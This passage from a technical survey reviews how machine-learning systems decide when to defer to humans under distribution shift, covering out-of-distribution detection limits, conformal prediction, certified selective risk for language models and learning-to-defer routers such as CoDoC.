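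Their nearest-neighbour score is neutral rather than low for very distant inputs, because these are about equally far from both groups. The system escalates such inputs only if the threshold is above that neutral value.

### Why detection can't work in general

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance in every setting, however much data it gets. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose 1% of familiar X-rays and 10% of unfamiliar ones share a certain appearance. If 1% of 10,000 films are unfamiliar, 99 familiar films and 10 unfamiliar ones look this way, so accepting them all causes fewer detection errors than flagging them all. If 20% are unfamiliar, the numbers are 80 and 200, so flagging them all is better. An algorithm trained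 only on familiar films can't learn from them what proportion of future films will be unfamiliar.

Detection can also be impossible when the familiar and new distributions don't overlap. Suppose the training examples are 2.1, 2.9 and 3.4, and a new input is 3.0. It could come from the familiar distribution or from a new one that fills the gaps between the examples. In the longer version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended the impossibility results from error rates to ranking, so dropping the fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem.

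Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that a detector can catch every unfamiliar input if all of them are more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one. The detector accepts anything within $\tau$ of a training example and flags everything else. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. Detailed inputs such as photographs can require an enormous number of examples, so practical detectors measure distance between features instead of between raw inputs. But a network's features may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, as the experiment with dogs showed.

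These worst-case results mean that success on several benchmarks can't guarantee success on the next kind of unfamiliar input, though a particular detector may still work in a particular hospital. Fang and colleagues similarly advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Abstaining with unlabelled target data

A system can get a guarantee under almost any shift if it has unlabelled inputs from the new setting and may escalate as many of them as necessary. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this PQ learning, after the source distribution $P$ and the target distribution $Q$. With high probability, their method satisfies

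$$P(\text{escalate a source case}) + P(\text{act and be wrong on a target case}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where the developer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired, given enough data.

The method escalates an input when the training data don't determine the answer, whether or not the input is familiar. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when a measurement lies in some unknown interval, and the training data contain "yes" at 3 and 5 and "no" at 1 and 8. The interval must start between 1 and 3 and end between 5 and 8, so the system escalates measurements in those two ranges. It can safely answer "no" to a measurement of 100, even though the training data contain nothing close to it.

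The system needs unlabelled target data if every training example is a "no". The "yes" interval could then lie in any gap between training examples, and escalating the inputs in every gap would mean escalating almost everything. With the target data, the system only needs to escalate inputs in the gaps that contain many target inputs.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier on the source data, then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on that data but often disagrees on the target inputs. It escalates the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. Rejectron resembles an ensemble, but it searches for disagreement instead of relying on random differences between networks.

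The guarantee limits escalations only on source data. On target data, the escalation rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the system escalates 1% of source cases, it may escalate up to 41% of target cases when the distance is 0.4, and all of them when there is no overlap.

Even a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee low selective risk, because the error term measures mistakes as a share of all target cases, not only those the system acts on. If that share is 1% but the system acts on only 5% of cases, 20% of its actions are wrong. The proof also assumes that the right answers follow an unchanging rule from a known, limited family, so it excludes concept shift. Goldwasser and colleagues add that escalations may fall unevenly on different groups of people, and that collecting more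 varied training data is sometimes a better remedy.

### Agents that know when to stop

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended PQ learning in *Learning When to Stop* to agents that imitate an expert and then face an environment that responds differently to their actions. The agent trains on recordings of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took in the original environment, plus recordings of only the situations the same expert met in the new one. For example, a developer might have full driving data from one city and only dashcam footage from another.

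The method, SeqRejectron, compares the agent with several validators, which are other policies that also fit the original recordings. In the simplest version, the agent stops as soon as a validator would choose a different action. When policies choose actions at random, the agent stops once the accumulated difference between their action probabilities passes a limit.

Goel and colleagues tested a practical approximation in which the expert took over whenever the agent stopped. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the unaided agent and the expert this closed.

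| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Original-environment runs with a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 40% heavier pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These figures don't measure how much work the expert did. An agent that handed over at the first step of every run in the new environment would close 100% of the gap. The method limits how often the agent stops in the original environment but not in the new one, where a large shift can make the agent stop in nearly every run.

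A simpler rule, which stopped when enough of the candidate policies disagreed with the agent, did about as well in every task except the pendulum. The choice of validators mattered more in the walking task. Validators trained to disagree with the agent on situations from the new environment closed 51% of the gap, compared with 16% for policies trained the same way as the agent, but on resampled data. The latter probably shared many of the agent's mistakes.

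SeqRejectron also works only if the danger becomes visible early enough. When the walking robot got a single shove at the start, stopping later recovered nothing, because the situations that followed looked normal. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late was worse than letting the agent continue. An operator would need an expert who can take over at any moment, as well as recordings of an expert acting in the new environment, and those recordings may not exist before deployment.

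### Watching a batch of inputs

A shift that is hard to detect from one input can be obvious from many. Suppose a confidence threshold normally accepts 80% of inputs but accepts only 60% after a shift. In a window of ten inputs, the expected number accepted falls from eight to six, but six or fewer would be accepted 12% of the time even without a shift. In a window of 50, the expected number falls from 40 to 30, and 30 or fewer would be accepted only about 0.1% of the time without a shift.

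In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) use this idea with ten thresholds at once. They calculate the lowest coverage to expect at each threshold from the source data, then raise an alarm if a window's coverage falls significantly below these limits. For a ResNet-50, the AUROC for telling shifted windows from normal ones was 0.78 with windows of ten inputs, 0.88 with 20 and 0.95 with 50. Because the method always compares windows with the original source data, a slow change can eventually trigger an alarm even if no two consecutive windows look different.

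The alarm comes too late for the first cases. In the earlier after-shift example, the system acted on 70% of cases and was wrong on 25% of those, so it would make about nine errors before the first window of 50 cases was full. A smaller window would respond sooner but be less reliable.

A window also does little to catch rare unfamiliar inputs. In the tests by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the whole window came from the shifted data. If only 1% of cases are unfamiliar, one appears in every two windows of 50 on average, which hardly changes the coverage. Their method also responds only when confidence falls, so it would miss a shift that lowers accuracy but leaves confidence unchanged. Comparing all the model's outputs with those on the source data could catch some of these shifts, if the outputs change in some way other than confidence.

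An alarm shows that the inputs have changed but not which answers are wrong. The operator can escalate every case for a while, or have humans review a random sample as described earlier.

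## Which statistical guarantees survive shift?

Some methods have a proven limit on how often a system fails. Each proof assumes something about how new cases relate to the tuning cases, and a shift can break that assumption.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model gives a confidence to each of several options, and someone has labelled nine tuning cases. The score of each case is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option. In increasing order, the nine scores are

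$$0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.12,\ 0.20,\ 0.25,\ 0.35,\ 0.50,\ 0.70,\ 0.85.$$

For a rate of 80%, the rule takes the score with rank $(9+1) \times 0.8 = 8$ (rounded up if necessary), which is 0.70. For a new case, the set includes every option with a confidence of at least 30%. If the confidences are 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains the first two options. If they are 90%, 7% and 3%, it contains only the first.

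The set misses the right option only if that option's score is above 0.70. The proof assumes that the nine tuning cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, so it falls among the lowest eight 80% of the time. The model doesn't need to be accurate or calibrated, but a worse model produces larger sets.

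Random draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but cases from before and after a shift generally aren't. Suppose prediction sets leave out every option that scores above 0.70. If half of the right options in a new setting score above that cutoff, the sets miss the right option half of the time, and the procedure doesn't detect this.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the rate at which prediction sets contain the right answer, not the share of cases on which a system acts alone.

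### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turns conformal prediction into an escalation rule called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then selects a set of these options, using the model's token probabilities for the letters that label them as confidences. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and it can see a metal bowl and a plastic one, the set should contain both options.

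The proof assumes that the human picks the right option if the set contains it and stops the robot if it doesn't. The plan then fails only when the set leaves out the right option. Ren and colleagues tuned the threshold on 400 labelled scenarios and made it slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the scenarios they happened to draw.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. KnowNo therefore treats each whole task as one case. A task's confidence is the lowest confidence the model gave to any of its correct steps.

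In a real kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot chose the right plan in 62%. In a test without the robot, GPT-3.5 replaced the original language model, PaLM 2-L. GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain answer letters, but KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time. The guarantee held because KnowNo compensated for the worse model by asking for help more often, 86% of the time.

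The guarantee covers all tasks together, including those where a human helped, so it doesn't limit selective risk. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans failed. If every failure came from a plan the robot chose alone, 39% of those plans failed. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in recognizing objects or carrying out the plan, and only 76% of the kitchen tasks succeeded. Ren and colleagues drew the tuning and test scenarios from the same distribution, so these results don't show what happens after a shift.

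### Weighting the tuning cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that the guarantee can survive a covariate shift if each tuning case gets a weight equal to the density ratio $w(x)$ described earlier. In the calculation of the threshold, tuning case $i$ then counts for a share

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new input. The new case gets the remaining share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, and counts as if its score were infinite.

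Suppose 99 tuning cases each have a weight of 1 and a new case has a weight of 20. The new case then has 20/119, or about 17%, of the total weight. If the sets may miss the right option at most 10% of the time, this share is above the limit, so the threshold becomes infinite and every option stays in the set. The system therefore escalates inputs that are much more common in the new setting than in the tuning data.

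Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on unshifted data, but only 82.2% after an artificial shift. Weighting raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8% with the true density ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

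As in recalibration, importance weighting reduces the effective sample size, which makes the threshold less stable. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only that effective number of tuning cases, its results varied from trial to trial about as much as those of the weighted method.

The wing data had only five input variables, and the two settings overlapped. Importance weighting did much worse in the earlier shift from handwritten digits to house numbers. This guarantee also fails if the estimated ratios are wrong, and the proof doesn't cover concept shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses similar weights for label shift, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers some shifts that depend on the data the system has already seen.

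### Moving the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped all assumptions about the data. Their method checks after each case whether the set contained the right answer, then updates the error rate that it uses to calculate the next threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate currently in use and $\gamma$ the step size. The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes balance one miss.

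After $T$ cases, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 10%, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak at first. If a sudden shift made every set miss, the system would make 23 errors in a row before $\alpha_t$ fell below zero and the sets included every option. A larger step size would react faster but make the threshold swing more.

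The adaptive method stayed close to its 90% target when predicting the daily volatility of stock prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed rule failed during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive method did not. The outcome is known every day, which makes this a favourable test for the adaptive method.

When a system acts alone, it may never learn whether it was right. If it counts cases without feedback as correct, $\alpha_t$ rises after each unnoticed error and the system acts alone more often. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by handing over randomly chosen cases to get their labels, about 10% of cases in a run of 1,000 or 1% in a run of a million. The guarantee then falls short of its target by an amount that shrinks as the run gets longer.

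Even when every outcome is known, this guarantee covers only the average over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the ordinary guarantee. The errors could all fall in one week, or on the cases where the system acted alone.

### Certifying selective risk

Another approach limits selective risk directly. Suppose a system accepts $n$ labelled tuning cases and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were $r$, this would happen with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence:

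$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

It takes 29 error-free cases to certify an error rate below 10%, and 299 to certify one below 1%. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this calculation to samples that contain errors.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied the bound to 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence on ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions point to wrong answers. Shen used 200 labelled questions from each set to choose thresholds. Testing more thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck, so Shen divided the allowed 5% chance of a false certificate among them. With 20 candidate thresholds, a 10% certificate would need 57 error-free answers instead of 29.

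Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set got a certificate for an error rate below 20%:

| Model | Questions | Coverage | Error rate on test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model was certified at a 10% error rate, even though Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.1% of the ARC questions it answered. Its true error rate was probably below 10%, but 200 questions were too few to prove it.

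Shen also proved two of the limits on recalibration described earlier. Adjusting a single confidence score can't improve the risk-coverage curve if the cases stay in the same order, and temperature scaling can't move a confidence across 50%. So if a model's stated confidence is always above 50% but its accuracy $a$ is below 50%, its ECE stays above $0.5 - a$ at any temperature. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so temperature scaling couldn't bring its ECE below 27.6%, and the best temperature left it at 28.3%. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 6%, but the model's AUROC was still 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

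The certificates hold only for new questions from the same distribution. When Shen reused thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% error rate, all five models exceeded that rate on TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. Fitting a separate temperature for each question set hardly changed its error rate.

### From harder questions to easier ones

Salem and colleagues also used the Clopper–Pearson bound, with an error budget of 10%, but they tuned their thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, and then applied them to ARC. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when they tuned the threshold on ARC. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none, compared with 84.9% and 29.4% when tuned on ARC.

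Qwen and Gemma were each wrong on more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions. No threshold met the budget on that dataset, even before the shift, so neither model had a certified threshold to transfer.

Labels from the new question set solved the problem for Llama. The table shows its coverage on ARC:

| Tuning data | 25 ARC labels | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro only | 28.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
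| MMLU-Pro and ARC | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |
| ARC only | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

With 25 labels, even a model that makes no errors can only be certified to have an error rate below 11.3%, so no threshold could be certified as meeting the 10% error budget. With 100 or more labels, Llama did better without the old data. Weighting the MMLU-Pro questions by estimated density ratios gave a coverage of about 38%.

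Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions protect against a narrower kind of shift, a change in the mix of difficulties. If each group stays within the budget, any new mixture of the groups does too. When hard questions became more common, Qwen and Llama stayed within the budget in every trial with separate thresholds, but exceeded it in 47% and 32% of trials with a single threshold. Gemma still exceeded it in 11% of trials with separate thresholds. This protection doesn't extend to new kinds of questions or to new behaviour on the same questions. When Qwen was given a new prompt to reason step by step, its error rate at the old threshold rose to 20%.

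Salem and colleagues' full method, hierarchical group-conditional risk control, makes the guarantee hold for all groups at once and uses a broader group's threshold when a small group has no usable one of its own. On unshifted ARC questions, it kept Qwen and Llama within the budget in all 500 trials, while a single threshold failed in 9% to 11%. But the hierarchical method cut Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48% and Llama's from 70% to 48%. A single threshold set to the same coverage protected the groups about as well, so most of the extra safety came from answering fewer questions. The hierarchical method's remaining advantage is that it finds a safe coverage automatically.

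### Is never acting a success?

A system that never acts alone satisfies any limit on its own errors. Shen rightly argues that refusing a certificate is useful because it exposes a missing capability and returns the decision to a human. But in the earlier example, escalating every case after the shift cost about half as much as acting on misplaced confidence, and more than twice as much as the system had cost before the shift. This approach also works only if humans can handle every case.

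Error measures can hide how few questions a model answers. Salem and colleagues' measure of excess risk counts only answered questions, so Gemma got a perfect score while answering 8% of all questions. They acknowledge the problem and report coverage alongside excess risk.

A rule can also keep working when its guarantee no longer holds. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tuned a conformal rule similar to KnowNo on household instructions for robots, then used it unchanged for an assembly cell and a delivery robot. The penalty was 1 for an unnecessary question about a clear instruction and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. Across six model configurations, the rule's average penalty in the new settings was 0.05 per instruction, compared with about 1 for asking about everything, and it carried out none of the 46 unsafe instructions.

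Derner notes that the conformal guarantee doesn't hold under such a change of domain. The new instructions were also probably easier, since simply asking the models what to do led to a loss of 0.83 per household instruction but only 0.31 per new one. The result is evidence that the rule can transfer, but not necessarily to a harder setting.

Whether a refusal to act is temporary depends on its cause. If the system merely lacks labels, escalation can supply them, because every case that a human answers correctly becomes a tuning case. Llama's coverage on ARC rose from zero to 70% with 500 labels. But when Salem and colleagues tuned thresholds on TriviaQA, none of the models could answer anything within the budget, even with 500 TriviaQA labels. The likely reason is that the models' confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, which more labels wouldn't fix. Salem and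 colleagues blame incompatible question sets, but a threshold tuned only on TriviaQA involves no transfer.

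## What happens to learned deferral when the data or the humans change?

Learning to defer estimates both the machine's and the human's chance of being right, whereas a confidence threshold uses only the machine's. Developers train a predictor together with a router, which sends each case to the predictor or the human, whichever is more likely to be right. A change in the data or in the human can make either estimate wrong.

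### The training objective

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave the method its name. In one of their examples, a model is poor at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should keep them. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to every escalation, is a special case of learned deferral where the human does equally well on every input.

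Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the objective its standard form. Write $h(x)$ for the machine's answer, $m$ for the human's and $y$ for the right one, and let $r(x)$ be 1 if the router sends the case to the human and 0 if it doesn't. Training should minimize

$$E\bigl[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\bigr].$$

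Only the errors of whoever makes the decision count. If $p_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $a(x)$ the probability that the human is right, the best router escalates when

$$a(x) \ge \max_k p_k(x).$$

The human's accuracy $a(x)$ now varies from case to case, so the earlier threshold $q - 1/R$ becomes $a(x) - 1/R$, where an error is as bad as $R$ escalations.

A network can't learn directly from error counts, because a small change to a weight usually changes no decision. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add a "defer" output to the $K$ class outputs and apply the softmax to all $K+1$ scores. With $s$ for the resulting probabilities, the training loss is

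$$-\log s_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term rewards the right class. The second rewards deferral, but only on training cases that the human got right. They proved that the minimum is at

$$s_k = \frac{p_k}{1+a}, \qquad s_{\text{defer}} = \frac{a}{1+a},$$

so the largest output always indicates the best choice. For example, if two classes have probabilities of 70% and 30% and the human is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 39%, 17% and 44%, and the system defers.

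Developers could instead train the classifier alone, estimate the human's accuracy separately and compare it with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example in which this works worse than training the classifier and router together. The human is perfect on a large group of cases whose pattern is too complex for a simple classifier. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both this group and a smaller, easier one, and does badly on both. A classifier trained with the router can specialize in the smaller group and leave the rest to the human. But it is then weakest on the cases the router normally sends to the human, so a router that starts keeping those cases by mistake will cause more errors than it would with a classifier trained alone.

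### When the comparison goes out of date

Suppose on one kind of case the machine is right 90% of the time and the human 85%. The router learns to send these cases to the machine. After a shift, the machine is right only 60% of the time, but the inputs look much the same, so the router still sends them to the machine. In 1,000 such cases the machine makes 400 errors, and the human would have made 150.

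The router can also keep escalating cases that it should now leave to the machine. On another kind of case, the human is right 90% of the time and the machine 85%, so the router escalates. If a less experienced colleague who is right only 60% of the time takes over, the router still escalates, and 1,000 cases again produce 400 errors instead of the 150 the machine would have made.

Four kinds of change can cause this:

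| Change | Example | Estimate that becomes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New inputs | Films from a new X-ray machine | The machine's accuracy, the human's or both |
| A new link between inputs and answers | A lower size limit for suspicious nodules | The machine's accuracy, and the human's if they still use the old limit |
| A different human | A radiologist from another hospital | The human's accuracy |
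| The same human, tired or out of practice | The last hours of a long shift | The human's accuracy, which now depends on time |

New inputs are a problem for both the router and the classifier. In Mozannar and Sontag's design, "defer" is one more output of the same network. Hein and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that, far from the training data, one output usually scores much higher than the others, and that output may not be "defer".

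Changes in the human are easier to notice. A hospital knows who is on duty and when the shift began, and it can later check the human's answers on escalated cases. Errors on the cases the machine keeps can stay hidden until somebody reviews a sample of those cases.

### When confidence is enough

A router that models both the predictor and whoever it defers to isn't always better than a confidence threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when a cascade of two models can rely on the first model's confidence alone. It can if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This holds, for instance, if the second model is equally accurate on every case.

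Deferring based on a confidence threshold fails if the second model is a specialist. Suppose the first model has a 70% chance of being right on case A and 60% on case B, while the second has 95% on A and 50% on B. The threshold would send B to the second model first, although only A benefits from the switch.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested confidence-based deferral with a small network that recognizes all the ImageNet classes and a larger one trained mainly on dogs. Deferring when the small network's confidence was low often sent photographs of other things to the dog specialist, which handled them badly. They then trained a small router that used only the first model's output probabilities to predict whether the second model would be right where the first was wrong. The router did better than confidence with the dog specialist, but offered little or no gain when the second model had been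 trained on all the classes.

To study distribution shift, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both models on photographs in which some classes had 500 examples and the others only 50, then tested them on equal numbers of each class. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, and the router learned to send those photographs to it. The router's advantage over confidence-based deferral grew as more classes became rare. This is a label shift among familiar classes, and they left out-of-distribution inputs to future work. They also found that the router could overfit badly, working well on its training data but not on new photographs from the same source.

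### Humans the router has never met

A standard router models one particular human, so a hospital would in principle need to retrain it for every new radiologist. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train one router for a population of experts. Each new expert first labels a small set of past cases with known answers, and the router receives these results along with each new case. In one version, an attention mechanism gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so the router can identify an expert who is poor overall but good at this kind of case.

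In one simulation, three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the machine did no better than chance on one cluster of cases. A router trained on the average expert deferred in the same region regardless of who was on duty, so it deferred too much to the worst expert and too little to the best. The population router instead deferred the whole cluster to the best expert and nothing to the worst.

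Tailor and colleagues also tested the method on everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each simulated expert was always right on one class (five for traffic signs) and right with some fixed probability on the others. The router learned from ten experts, and the test used five of these and five new ones. The method's lead over the average-expert router was clearest when the experts differed most, and it narrowed as they became more alike.

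Real colleagues may differ by much less than these experts did. If an expert is right 85% of the time on one kind of case, estimating that rate from 50 past cases of that kind gives a standard error of 5 points, which is as large as the machine's lead in the first routing example. The 50 cases used for photographs and traffic signs were spread over many classes, so each class had far fewer than 50.

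If the router has no past cases for an expert, it keeps nearly 99% of cases for the machine instead of deferring them. Tailor and colleagues call this safe because the router has no information about the expert, but it is safe only if the machine is reliable. In an unfamiliar setting, a lack of past cases for a new doctor would stop almost all escalation to that doctor. Their alternative, falling back on a router for the average expert, seems better. The method also assumes that new experts come from the same population as the old ones and don't change afterwards.

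### Humans who change during the day

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the human's accuracy vary over time. One of its routers has a separate deferral score for each step of a work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. This router also receives feedback on whether the human's recent answers were right, but only for cases it escalated.

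Each of the three simulated experts imitates a person who labelled 200 small photographs for an earlier study. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had a brief lapse, and annotator 54 declined more gently. The table shows the accuracy of human and machine together.

| Router | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
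| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The recurrent router did almost as well without feedback, so it had mostly learned when each person tends to get worse, which is useful only if the pattern repeats. When simulated accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five steps, its lead over the router that ignores time shrank from 2.2 to 0.7 points for annotator 1004. Feedback mattered more during these drops but never added more than about 0.6 points.

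The gains carried over to the annotators' real answers, although annotator 54's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But these three annotators were unusual. Only 18 of the 2,571 annotators lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session.

Fatigue may matter more in medicine. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists' specificity on mammograms (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In their own chest X-ray test, they took the pattern of a working week from a study of radiology residents and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%. This drift was too small to change the routing decisions, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. With the amplified drift, the recurrent router raised the average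 AUROC for detecting disease from 0.79 to 0.84. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of real performance.

None of the simulations lasts longer than a working week, so they don't cover how people's skills fade over months when a machine handles most of the cases. If the router stops escalating to a tired human, it also gets no evidence that the human has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally escalating a case to check, much like the random handovers that Skalse and colleagues use to collect labels.

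The more serious limitation is that these methods assume the inputs and correct answers don't shift. Suppose the machine's accuracy on some cases has fallen from 90% to 60%, while fatigue has lowered the human's from 95% to 80%. A router that detects only the human's decline will start giving these cases to the machine, because it still rates the machine at 90%, although the human is now 20 points more accurate. Mou and colleagues warn that their method can reduce human oversight when the machine is wrong.

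### A deferral system at a new hospital

The best medical evidence comes from CoDoC, a Google and DeepMind system described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). Hospitals usually can't modify a commercial diagnostic model, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and trains only the router. For each past case it needs the model's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each confidence level, smooths these estimates, and defers to the clinician wherever the clinician does better, typically at middle levels, where there are no clear signs of either disease or health.

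On British mammograms, the usual procedure of two readers, with a third opinion if necessary, found 67.6% of cancers and had a specificity of 96.1%. With CoDoC deferring to the same procedure, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%, and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

Dvijotham and colleagues then moved the diagnostic model to an American screening centre whose patients it had not been trained on. Its accuracy clearly dropped. They retrained the router on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer, and tested it on 8,981 others. CoDoC can favour either finding more cancers or raising fewer false alarms:

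| | Cancers found | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Model alone | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 56.9% | 87.5% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 50.0% | 91.2% |

CoDoC beat both the model and the radiologist while using about half of the radiologist's readings. Its gain over the radiologist in cancers found is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13.2 points.

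The test shows that a hospital can adapt the router to a weakened model, but not that a router tuned in Britain would still work in America. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because CoDoC's only information about a new case is the model's confidence. If a given confidence corresponds to a different accuracy at the new hospital, the old deferral range will be in the wrong place.

Dvijotham and colleagues report that as few as 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the model and the clinician. At the cancer rate in the local tuning set, 40 randomly chosen cases would contain fewer than one cancer on average, so a hospital would probably have to select the cases deliberately.

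Changing the clinician caused fewer problems. CoDoC improved the results of every British reader whose opinions hadn't been used to tune it, raising the share of cancers found by 5.4 percentage points on average. But these readers worked in the same screening programme as the readers whose opinions had been used, and presumably had similar training.

Retuning doesn't always help. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models that had no previous training at the site. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and chose them using the test answers. Even this produced almost no gain, so no rule based on those models' confidence could have helped much.

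All of these results come from past cases that clinicians had read without seeing the model's output. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) stress in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that nobody had tried CoDoC in a working clinic.

### How often researchers test shifted inputs

Research on learned deferral has studied changes in the human more than changes in the inputs. Tailor and colleagues change the expert, and Mou and colleagues change the expert's accuracy. Jitkrittum and colleagues change only how common each class is. Dvijotham and colleagues use a new population but retune the router first.

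*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tests the problem more directly, using images with moderate blur or noise. Learned routers did badly. When a router was trained together with its classifier, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made the system defer less, so an operator trying to make the system more cautious could have made it less cautious. A router trained after its classifier avoided this fault but still performed poorly, especially on noisy images. Rules based on the classifier's uncertainty held up better. The best of them used SWAG, which averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights, and the worst used Monte Carlo dropout. This is only one study with artificial corruptions, but it suggests that the extra information in a learned router can make deferral worse once the inputs change.

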